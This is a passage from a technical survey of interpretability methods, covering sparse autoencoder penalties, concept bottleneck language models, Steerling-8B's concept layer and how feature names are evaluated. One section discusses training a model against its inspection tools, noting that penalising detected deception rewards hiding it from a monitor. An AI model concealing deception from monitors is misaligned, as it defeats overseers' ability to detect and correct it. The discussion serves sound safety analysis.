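where $G(i)$ is the group that contains feature $i$. Since the groups change at every step, any two similar features eventually meet.

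Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on 500 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 25 to 130 features active per token. Their main baseline was a BatchTopK SAE, which applies top-k selection across a whole batch so that some inputs can use more features than others. OrtSAE reduced the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour by a factor of 2.7. With 70 active features, absorption fell by 65%, composition fell by 15%, and the number of distinct features rose by 9%. Reconstruction was slightly worse.

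The penalty removed some specific faults, but the typical feature was no easier to describe, and scores for how well a language model could explain the features were about the same as for the baseline. The penalty also cannot prevent the simplest form of hedging, where the SAE has only one feature, because there is no second feature to compare it with.

The features of such a dictionary cannot all be orthogonal. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so by the bound that Liu and colleagues used, at least two of 65,536 features must overlap by 0.02 or more. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) therefore penalizes the squared overlaps between feature directions to make the features "almost orthogonal".

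Some overlap may also be worth keeping. Prieto and colleagues showed that networks can benefit from overlapping directions for related words such as "December" and "Christmas". The method in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) allows such overlap by choosing features one at a time. After each choice, it subtracts what that feature explains and uses the remainder to choose the next. Each feature only needs to add something new to those already chosen for the same input, so the dictionary as a whole can contain similar directions.

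Jin and colleagues argue that OrtSAE tackles absorption only indirectly, because absorption affects which features are active. Their penalty, C²R, compares the activations of each feature and its closest neighbour across a batch. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in eight texts. If one feature represents it in all eight, its activation vector has length $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.83$. If two features cover four texts each, the lengths add up to 2 + 2 = 4. The usual sparsity penalty is 8 in both cases, but a penalty on the lengths is smaller for a single feature. C²R weights this penalty by the squared similarity of the two features' directions, so it does not merge unrelated features. The mathematical guarantee holds only under a condition on the activations, and 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs the team tested met it.

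Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine directions and activations in one measure. For features $i$ and $j$, effective interference is

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

the overlap of the directions times the average product of the activations. Two features that overlap by 0.9 but are never active together have an effective interference of zero. Two that overlap by only 0.1, and are both active at strength 1 on half of all inputs, have 0.05.

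When Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap between directions grew during training, while effective interference peaked and then fell. The SAEs had mainly separated the features that were active together. This suggests that a penalty on all overlaps penalizes some of them unnecessarily. However, the interference measure does not distinguish harmful interactions from harmless ones. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and the positive ones were larger.

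### Decorrelation as a sign of monosemanticity

If polysemantic units respond to overlapping sets of concepts, their activations should tend to correlate. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan et al., 2024) therefore proposed low correlation as a sign that a language model's units are monosemantic. Earlier work had suggested that reducing monosemanticity improves a model, but Yan and colleagues found that this did not hold for other models. When they added a decorrelation penalty while training models on human preferences, activations became more varied and sparser, and the models matched the preferences better.

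These results support decorrelation as a training method, but they are weaker evidence that it measures monosemanticity. Take two uncorrelated units with equal variance, one for "cat" and one for "bridge", with activations $a$ and $b$. Replace them with

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The rotated units are also uncorrelated, but both respond to cats and bridges. Concept whitening depends on this freedom to rotate, which is also why Chen and colleagues needed labelled examples to find the right axes. Conversely, perfect detectors for "airplane" and "sky" are monosemantic even though they correlate at 0.6.

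Sparsity can help distinguish the original "cat" and "bridge" units from the mixed ones. If each concept occurs independently on 5% of inputs, the original units are each active on 5% of inputs and the mixed ones on almost 10%. For named concepts, developers can compare the correlation between two units with the correlation between their labels. If the labels correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.9 between the units suggests that they have partly merged. A correlation near zero suggests that the units are inaccurate or that training has decorrelated them too much.

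## Building a concept layer into a language model

An image classifier needs only a short list of concepts because it chooses among a fixed set of classes. A language model has to continue any text, and no handwritten list would cover every concept it needs for that. Its concept layer therefore needs an unlabelled channel for whatever the list leaves out, and a much longer list if the named concepts are to explain more than the topic. CB-LLM adds a few named concepts to a pretrained language model. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, which its developers trained with the rest of the model from the start.

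### Adding concepts to a finished model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions of CB-LLM, one that classifies text and one that generates it. The classifier is built much like Label-free CBM, except that ChatGPT lists the concepts and a sentence-embedding model scores each text against them.

The embedding model makes mistakes, so the team corrected its scores with the class labels. ChatGPT had listed each concept for one class, and the correction set the concept's score to zero in texts from any other class. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four datasets. The corrected models came within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on two datasets and slightly beat it on the other two.

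But the correction also makes the concept labels depend on the review's class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its target is zero in a positive review that complains about the price. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", which is a form of leakage. Human raters gave the units 4.12 out of 5 for how well their names fitted the texts that activated them most, compared with 2.75 for a bottleneck labelled by a language model. Raters would not notice the leakage in this test, because negative reviews about high prices still fit the name "overpriced".

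The text-generating version starts from Llama 3 8B, an open language model. Its final layer reads a concept layer and an unlabelled layer side by side, so it could rely on the unlabelled layer alone. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier give every concept equal probability. The concepts were the class labels of each dataset.

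To test whether a concept could control the generated text, the team set its activation to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100-token texts without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether they matched the concept. Perplexity measures how unlikely the texts are under the original Llama 3 8B, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Dataset | Concepts | On target with adversarial training | On target without it | Perplexity of CB-LLM | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned model |
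|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training made the named units much more effective. Perplexity was 1.4 to 2 times the ordinary model's on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues describe it as similar. As with the cross-covariance penalty, the unlabelled layer could still hold a copy of the concept that only a nonlinear classifier can detect, because the adversary is linear.

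### Labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, human-understandable concepts and its training data.

Training such a model from the start requires concept labels for all of its training text. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list of concepts, so they built a labelling system called Atlas. It works in three stages:

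1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, wrote free-form tags for 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remained, and labels for tone, demographic references and safety-relevant content brought the total to 33,732.
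3. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts to passages, and then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

Mistral Small also scored how clearly each tag or concept was present in a passage, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller network's predictions 2.94. The team counted a score of 2 as a success, but the judge's instructions define 2 as "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". Human raters scored small samples of tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher. Even so, many of the labels that Steerling learned from probably mark topics that a passage barely touches on.

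The concept names did better when tested. Nine people reviewed 100 concepts, seeing only the words that occur unusually often in passages with each concept. They reported a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar concepts. These ratings support the names as summaries of typical words, but they do not show whether the labels on individual passages are right.

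### Known part, discovered part and residual

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order. For each token, the main network computes a state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would multiply this state by an output matrix to get a score for every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

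$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_{i} k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_{j} u_j U_j .$$

The known part $\hat k$ adds up the directions $K_i$ of the 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by its activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The discovered part $\hat u$ does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. If $W_y$ is the output vector for token $y$, the token's score is

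$$\text{score}(y) = s_{\text{known}} + s_{\text{disc}} + s_{\text{res}},$$

where the three terms are the dot products of $W_y$ with the known part, the discovered part and the residual.

Suppose the concept "contract law" adds 2.5 to the score of the token "breach" at its full activation of 1. At an activation of 0.8, it adds 2.0. Users can rank concepts by these contributions to see which ones raised a token's score the most.

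At first, all the discovered concepts could contribute to each token. In a later training stage, the team kept only the 32 known and 128 discovered concepts with the largest activations for each token. A user then has at most 160 concept contributions to inspect for each token, plus the residual.

The layer has 134,928 directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is superposition as Elhage and colleagues use the term. Madsen and colleagues write that this design "sidesteps superposition by construction" because every concept has its own learned direction. But labels only determine which direction belongs to which name, and don't prevent the directions from overlapping. The discovered concepts are even more crowded because the model saves memory by building all their directions from 256 shared ones. By the bound that Liu and colleagues used, some pair of discovered concepts must therefore overlap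 by at least 0.06.

The discovered concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding the tokens that each direction promotes most and looking for a common theme. Themes include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. Discovered concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model, while known ones typically scored 0.35 to 0.45. A language model rated both groups at about 7 to 8 out of 10 for crispness. These names describe what a concept makes the model write, which may differ from the text that activates it.

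### Four losses

Training combines four losses. The language-modelling loss measures how well the model fills in masked tokens.

The concept loss compares known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage and does not mark the tokens where the concept occurs. The model therefore computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the masked tokens of the passage:

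$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}),$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$. One token with an activation of 0.95 is enough for a probability of 0.95, but so are 100 tokens with an activation of 0.03 each. The loss therefore does not ensure that a concept is active at the words that express it.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a missing label as "unknown" rather than "negative", but its formula for the concept loss penalises the model for predicting any concept without a label, as if Atlas had labelled it negative.

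The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the directions of the correct known concepts. The independence loss penalizes cross-covariance between the known and discovered parts, which is meant to stop the discovered concepts from duplicating the known ones. Both losses update only the part of the network that computes the discovered concepts.

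Early in training, the predicted concepts are mostly wrong, so the team replaced them with the true ones from the labels before the model computed its output, a method called teacher forcing. They did this every time at first, and half the time from the midpoint of pretraining onwards. Teacher forcing also makes it harder for the language-modelling loss to push extra information into the named units. In smaller test models, a score for how well concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when the team reduced the replacement rate to zero during pretraining, compared with about 3.7 when the rate stayed at one half. The final model has to work without labels, so the team phased out the replacement later.

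### What exact attribution guarantees

Madsen and colleagues call the contributions exact because the parts add up to the token's score without any approximation. This is correct, but it would be just as correct for meaningless concepts. By definition, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$, so when the trained model is in use,

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + (h - \hat k - \hat u) = h .$$

Suppose that $h$ is (3, 1) and that a token has the output vector (1, 1), which gives it a score of 4. If the known part is (2, 0) and the discovered part is (0, 1), the residual is (1, 0), and the contributions are 2, 1 and 1. If the known part were instead an arbitrary vector, such as (10, 0), the residual would be (−7, 0), and the contributions would be 10, 1 and −7, which still add up to 4.

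If a user switches off a concept and the model recomputes the residual, the residual replaces the concept's contribution and the output stays the same. If the residual stays fixed, each token's score changes by exactly the concept's contribution. However, subtracting any vector from the final state of an ordinary language model changes its scores just as predictably. The calculation also doesn't explain why the concept was active or how changing one token will affect later ones.

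The residual also reduces the pressure on the model to use its concepts. If the residual always made up for whatever the concepts missed, the language-modelling loss would be the same whatever concepts the layer predicted. The team therefore applied dropout to the residual during training, removing parts of it at random, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later.

Ismail and colleagues described an earlier design that passed only the known and discovered parts to the output. They reported that it performed almost as well as models without a concept layer. But when Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

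Whether the attribution is useful therefore depends on how much of the output comes from concepts. The team measures this with

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{disc}}|}{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{disc}}| + |s_{\text{res}}|} .$$

Steerling's concept contribution was between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the stage of training. Guide Labs describes the residual in its software package as a "small correction term". But the measure ignores signs, so large contributions from concepts raise it even when they cancel out. For example, if known concepts contribute 5, discovered concepts −4.5 and the residual 0.5, the concept contribution is 9.5 out of 10, or 95%, although the token's score is 1 and half of that comes from the residual.

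The measure also combines known and discovered concepts, so a model could score 0.89 while its known concepts contributed almost nothing. Reporting the three signed contributions separately would avoid both problems.

The announcement's other two kinds of tracing are less direct. The system traces an output to the training data by retrieving the passages most similar to the output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused it. The system traces an output to the input by gradually changing each input token from a mask into the real token and adding up the effects on the score. Madsen and colleagues argue that this method suits Steerling because the model learned in training to treat a mask as missing information. But the model was trained only on masks and real tokens, not on the mixtures of the two that this method uses.

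### How the measures changed during training

Besides concept contribution, Madsen and colleagues track the concept loss, the independence loss and an alignment score. For the alignment score, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name fits the tokens that its direction promotes most.

| Measure | Better if | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
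| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment with names | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In the team's test of its labelling network, passages averaged 8.3 predicted concepts. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8.3 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0023, which rounds to the same 0.002. Precision and recall for each concept would be more informative.

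The independence loss is also hard to interpret by itself because its value grows with the size of the activations and the number of tokens in a batch. Its changes over time are more useful, and not all of them were improvements.

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The independence loss stayed low for most of that time, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that were changing over the same period. The share of masked tokens rose gradually from about 20% to 80%, which left the model with little context, and teacher forcing became less frequent. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test the two causes separately.

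They have better evidence that heavy masking harmed the model's knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The team continued training the final checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens, once with heavy masking and once with a uniform mix of masking rates. MMLU accuracy was 28.0% with heavy masking and 41.6% with the uniform mix.

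Mid-training used the uniform mix for a further 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. The team also phased out teacher forcing, introduced the limit of 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, and added a penalty on dependence between the known concepts and the residual. The independence loss fell by 19%, but the cause is uncertain because the team made several changes at once. In smaller models, a similar final stage that included the limit had reduced the loss by a factor of three to ten.

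Instruction tuning, which taught the model to answer requests, then raised the independence loss by 85%, to a level 50% higher than after pretraining, even though the training still included the independence penalty. Madsen and colleagues call this change a decrease but correctly interpret it as more overlap between known and discovered concepts. They suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where a reply can differ a lot from the question before it. The instruction-tuned version, which most people would use, therefore has the least separation between known and discovered concepts, although it has the highest concept contribution and alignment.

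### Steering

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the team adds the concept's direction to the model's state at every masked token, in a chosen layer and every layer after it. Concepts differ in how strongly they affect the output, so the team scales each direction until its largest effect on any token's score reaches a fixed target.

Subtracting a concept's direction to steer the model away from that concept lowers the scores of tokens the direction promotes, but also raises the scores of tokens it discourages. When the team subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now apply a ReLU so that only the scores of promoted tokens change.

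In a test of steering towards 72 random concepts, a language model rated each generated text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, and again from 0 to 2 on its quality. The harmonic mean combines the two averages and is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
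| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active in the concept layer at any steering strength. The model had never been trained with added directions, so during mid-training the team added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed it. They also used two further losses, one that rewarded the concept layer for activating the concept and one that rewarded the model for predicting words typical of it.

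Steering improved, but it only matched naming the concept in a prompt, and the team reports no prompting score for the mid-trained model. The special training accounts for only part of the improvement. In a shorter experiment, mid-training without it reached a concept score of 1.21 and a quality score of 0.99. Adding it raised these scores to 1.24 and 1.14, so it helped mainly with quality.

Steering acts on earlier layers, while the exact decomposition applies only after the last one, so these results are not evidence for the decomposition. The step from the final state to the output scores is linear, but the layers between the steered layer and the final state are not. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how much this can matter in ordinary language models. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths.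 Two other vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. A direction that means "contract law" at one strength may therefore mean something else at another.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", a small penalty that stays constant as the model grows. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models with and without a concept layer, whose main networks had 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the results and used the curves to predict Steerling's performance.

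For models with a concept layer, the largest runs used about 31 times as much compute as the smallest. Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of these runs, so predicting its results was a demanding test. The best curve predicted a language-modelling loss of 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, which makes perplexity about 12% higher than predicted.

The fits do not establish that a concept layer raises loss by a fixed amount. Loss fell faster with compute in models with the layer, so the gap changed with scale. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the smallest models, in which the concept layer made up 89% of the parameters and probably hurt performance. In Steerling, it makes up about 4%. For diffusion models, the 90% interval for the loss that would remain with unlimited compute is roughly 0.14 to 2.47 with a concept layer and 1.95 to 2.84 without one. These intervals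 are so wide that the layer's long-run effect on loss remains uncertain. The most direct test would be to train an eight-billion-parameter model on the same data without a concept layer.

The team tried two kinds of curve for the interpretability measures. One uses only total compute, and the other treats the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured after mid-training |
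|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment with names | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Among the small diffusion models, the compute curves explained 50% to 75% of the variation in each measure, and the more detailed curves explained 88% to 94%. But the detailed curves did not always predict better, and the one for the independence loss underestimated it by a factor of 2.5. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this loss was lower than the compute curve predicted. After instruction tuning, however, it was higher than both curves predicted.

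All four measures improved with compute among the small models. The evidence is weakest for the independence loss, whose long-run value has a 90% interval of 0 to about 3.7, and for the concept loss, where the differences are tiny. Ismail and colleagues had tested concept detection with a different score, the area under the ROC curve, and found no change with model size.

The detailed curves also suggest a trade-off between model size and training length. For a given amount of compute, larger models had lower concept and independence losses, while longer training improved alignment with names, so no single split was best for every measure.

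### Performance against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size, all released between 2023 and early 2025. The averages cover seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after. LLaDA, like Steerling, is a diffusion model.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
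| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The team describes Steerling's base model as within about 10% of its peers on average. Its score is 6.2 points, or 11%, below the 57.8 average of the six other base models, and 15.7 points below the best of them. The other six used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, which could account for much of the difference.

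The gap is larger after instruction tuning. The five other models average 45.4, and Steerling scores 11.8 points, or 26%, below that average and 21.8 points below the best model. Four benchmarks appear in both comparisons: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (a science test), and two mathematics tests. On these, the five models' average rose from 42.8 to 53.5 while Steerling's rose from 37.8 to 38.7, so the gap grew from 5 points to almost 15.

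Factors other than the concept layer may explain the instruction-tuned model's weaker results. Steerling had only one stage of instruction tuning, the scores come from several publications, and testing methods differ. Still, the evidence that interpretability reduces performance only slightly is much stronger for the base model than for the instruction-tuned one.

### Training on interpretability measures

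After the public release, simulus criticized *Steerling-8B* in *simulus shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Simulus called the concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the results of the tools people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce good results on those tools without becoming easier to understand. Simulus argued that *Steerling-8B* could appear interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

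The developers see more risk in waiting until after training to make a model interpretable. Adebayo (2024) argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. Madsen and colleagues point out more specifically that a classifier can find a concept in a model's activations even if the model never uses it, and that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Ordinary training does not push a model to organise its activations around human concepts. If developers fix the list of concepts in advance and build them into the model's computation, different training runs at least share the same list.

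Each concept contributes to the score of every token, so the named concepts do affect the model's output. But because the three parts always add up to the original state, the main network could do most of its work in some other form, and the concept layer could then describe the result in terms of concepts. The concept loss rewards accurate descriptions, whether or not the earlier layers use those concepts in their computation.

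The objection is strongest when a measure also served as a training target. The team trained Steerling directly on the concept and independence losses, and the reconstruction loss and residual dropout both encourage a high concept contribution. Alignment with names was a more independent check at first, since no pretraining loss rewarded it directly. But during mid-training, the team added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for predicting words typical of that concept, which is close to what the alignment score measures. For this reason, outside tests of Steerling-8B, covered in the section on interventions, are more informative.

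In the most worrying cases of the forbidden technique, developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects deception, which rewards the model for hiding deception from the monitor. Steerling's concept loss instead rewards the model for reporting what is in a text, so it creates no direct incentive to hide anything. That could change if developers later trained the model to keep particular concepts inactive. Madsen and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, which is to use concepts in the rewards for further training to target which concepts a model uses to decide.

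Leakage can occur without such an incentive, and none of the four measures would reliably detect it. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution would correctly predict the effect of changing the unit, but the unit's name would mislead the user. The leakage tests described earlier could reveal this if the labels are accurate enough to serve as a reference.

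## Comparing how readable concept units and sparse autoencoder features are

The units of a concept layer come with names that readers need to check, whereas SAE features have to be named before anyone can check the names. If an SAE feature's name turns out to be wrong, the fault may lie with the feature or with the naming. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from the language model Gemma 2 9B. One feature identified Italian entries in a test set almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.989, but GPT-4o had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

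Zhang and colleagues show that finding a unit for a concept and finding a name for a unit can give different results. Suppose a feature is active on all 100 tigers in a collection of photographs and also on 300 cars. Someone looking for a tiger unit may choose it because it misses no tigers. Someone naming it from the photographs that activate it would probably call it "car". Concept layers start from the concept and SAEs usually start from the unit, so a fair comparison has to test both systems on both tasks.

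### A fair protocol

Ideally, the two systems should differ only in how they got their units. That takes several precautions.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Same model, layer and training data | The difference may come from the activations underneath |
| Same number of units | The larger set has more chances of a lucky match |
| Same number of active units | Sparser units may be easier to name, whatever their origin |
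| Same labelling effort | One system may simply have had more help |
| Names tested on unseen text or images | A name can fit the examples that suggested it and no others |
| Units drawn at random, rare ones included | Frequent and hand-picked units make a system look better |
| A random baseline | Nobody knows what score a meaningless unit would get |

When more units are tested, more meaningless ones are likely to match a concept by chance. Suppose a meaningless unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given concept well enough to pass a test. Among 100 such units, there is about a 10% chance that at least one passes. Among 65,536, about 66 pass on average.

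Since sigmoid scores are never exactly zero, testers can match the number of active units by keeping only the $k$ largest concept scores for each input, with $k$ equal to the SAE's L0. They can measure labelling effort in hours. If experts spend 50 hours labelling examples for the concept layer, other experts should get 50 hours to name and check the SAE's features.

It also helps to hide the concept units' names and put the units through the same naming procedure as the features. If a unit closely matches its labels but the procedure gives it a bad name, the procedure is at fault.

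Leaving out rare units can hide most of an SAE's failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were thousands of times more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. The test was hard because it had only five dimensions for each active direction, while an SAE with 160 active features on Gemma 2 2B has about 14.

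### Naming a feature and testing the name

Most studies now use language models to name features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 features at random from each SAE, leaving out dead ones. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description based on up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used only this description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Fifty of these passages activated it at various strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

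Suppose the description is "contract law" and the predictions come out like this:

| | Predicted active | Predicted inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 active passages | 42 | 8 |
| 50 inactive passages | 3 | 47 |

The score is (42 + 47) / 100 = 0.89, but half of the test passages activate the feature, a much higher share than in ordinary text. If the feature is active on one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 passages include 100 active ones, and the name fits 84 of them. The name also fits 6% of the 99,900 inactive passages, or 5,994, so only about 1.4% of the passages that fit the name would activate the feature.

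The inactive passages are also too easy to rule out. Few random passages are about law, so the name "law" might score as well as "contract law". Using passages about criminal or tax law as inactive examples would show whether the narrower name is justified.

A feature with two meanings can still score fairly high. If 25 of its active passages are about contract law and 25 are about tennis, the name "contract law" fits the first 25 and probably rules out all the inactive ones, for a score of 0.75. An average of 0.75 could therefore mean that every feature's name fits only half of its active passages.

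A high average does not even show that the language model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models of many sizes with SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar naming and reconstruction scores. One likely reason is that even a random network gives similar activations to repeated uses of a word, so an SAE trained on it can find features for words and phrases.

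An SAE can also get higher naming scores while reconstructing the model's activations less accurately. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling of training data with a method that favours activations far from those already chosen. This method gave higher naming scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but generally worse reconstruction.

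### Concept separability

With labelled data, testers can skip the names and measure how differently a unit responds to different concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For each of $k$ concepts, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of the unit's activation on inputs with concept $i$. If $M$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits, the unit's score is

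$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}} .$$

A unit's score is 0 if the unit responds identically to all concepts and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. A layer's score is the average of its units' scores.

If a binary unit is on for 90% of texts about law and 10% of texts about sport, it is on half the time on average, so $H(M)$ is 1 bit. The entropy within each topic is 0.469 bits, so the score is $\sqrt{1 - 0.469} = 0.73$. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the score would be 0.17.

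Fereidouni and colleagues compared the units of Gemma 2 2B with SAE features on five labelled datasets.

| Units | Active at once | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia entries | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 285 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
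| SAE, 65,000 features | 197 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The SAEs scored higher on every dataset, and the same was true for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. A simpler count gave a similar result. The team listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech. In the original model, about 38% of the listed units were on all four lists, compared with about 18% in the smaller SAE.

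However, one scoring rule favours the SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 if all its activations come from a single concept, so a feature that is active on only one text gets a perfect score. With four equally common topics, a feature active on two unrelated texts has a one in four chance of a perfect score. The original model's units are active on every input, so they can't benefit from this rule. Larger and sparser SAEs tend to have more features that are rarely active, so the rule may explain part of the pattern in the table. Reporting the scores without these features would show how much of the pattern it explains.

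The rule would also distort a comparison with a concept layer. A perfect detector for one of four news topics scores 1 as an SAE feature, because it is zero for the other three topics. The same detector as a sigmoid unit outputs something like 0.01 for those topics, so the rule does not apply and the formula gives $\sqrt{0.811/2} = 0.64$.

Separable responses also don't guarantee that a unit has one meaning. A unit with an activation of 10 for sport, 20 for business, 30 for science and 40 for world news would score 1, although it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that units with clearly separate responses can still count as monosemantic. That makes sense for controlling the model, and their score predicted how selectively they could remove a concept (a correlation of 0.77). But a reader who knows only that the unit is active can't tell which of the four topics the text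 is about.

The advantage of SAEs was less consistent in an earlier version of the study (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), which also used film reviews labelled positive or negative. On one such dataset, the SAE with 16,000 features scored 0.39, but the one with 65,000 scored only 0.22, close to the original model's 0.18.

### Scores that need no concept labels

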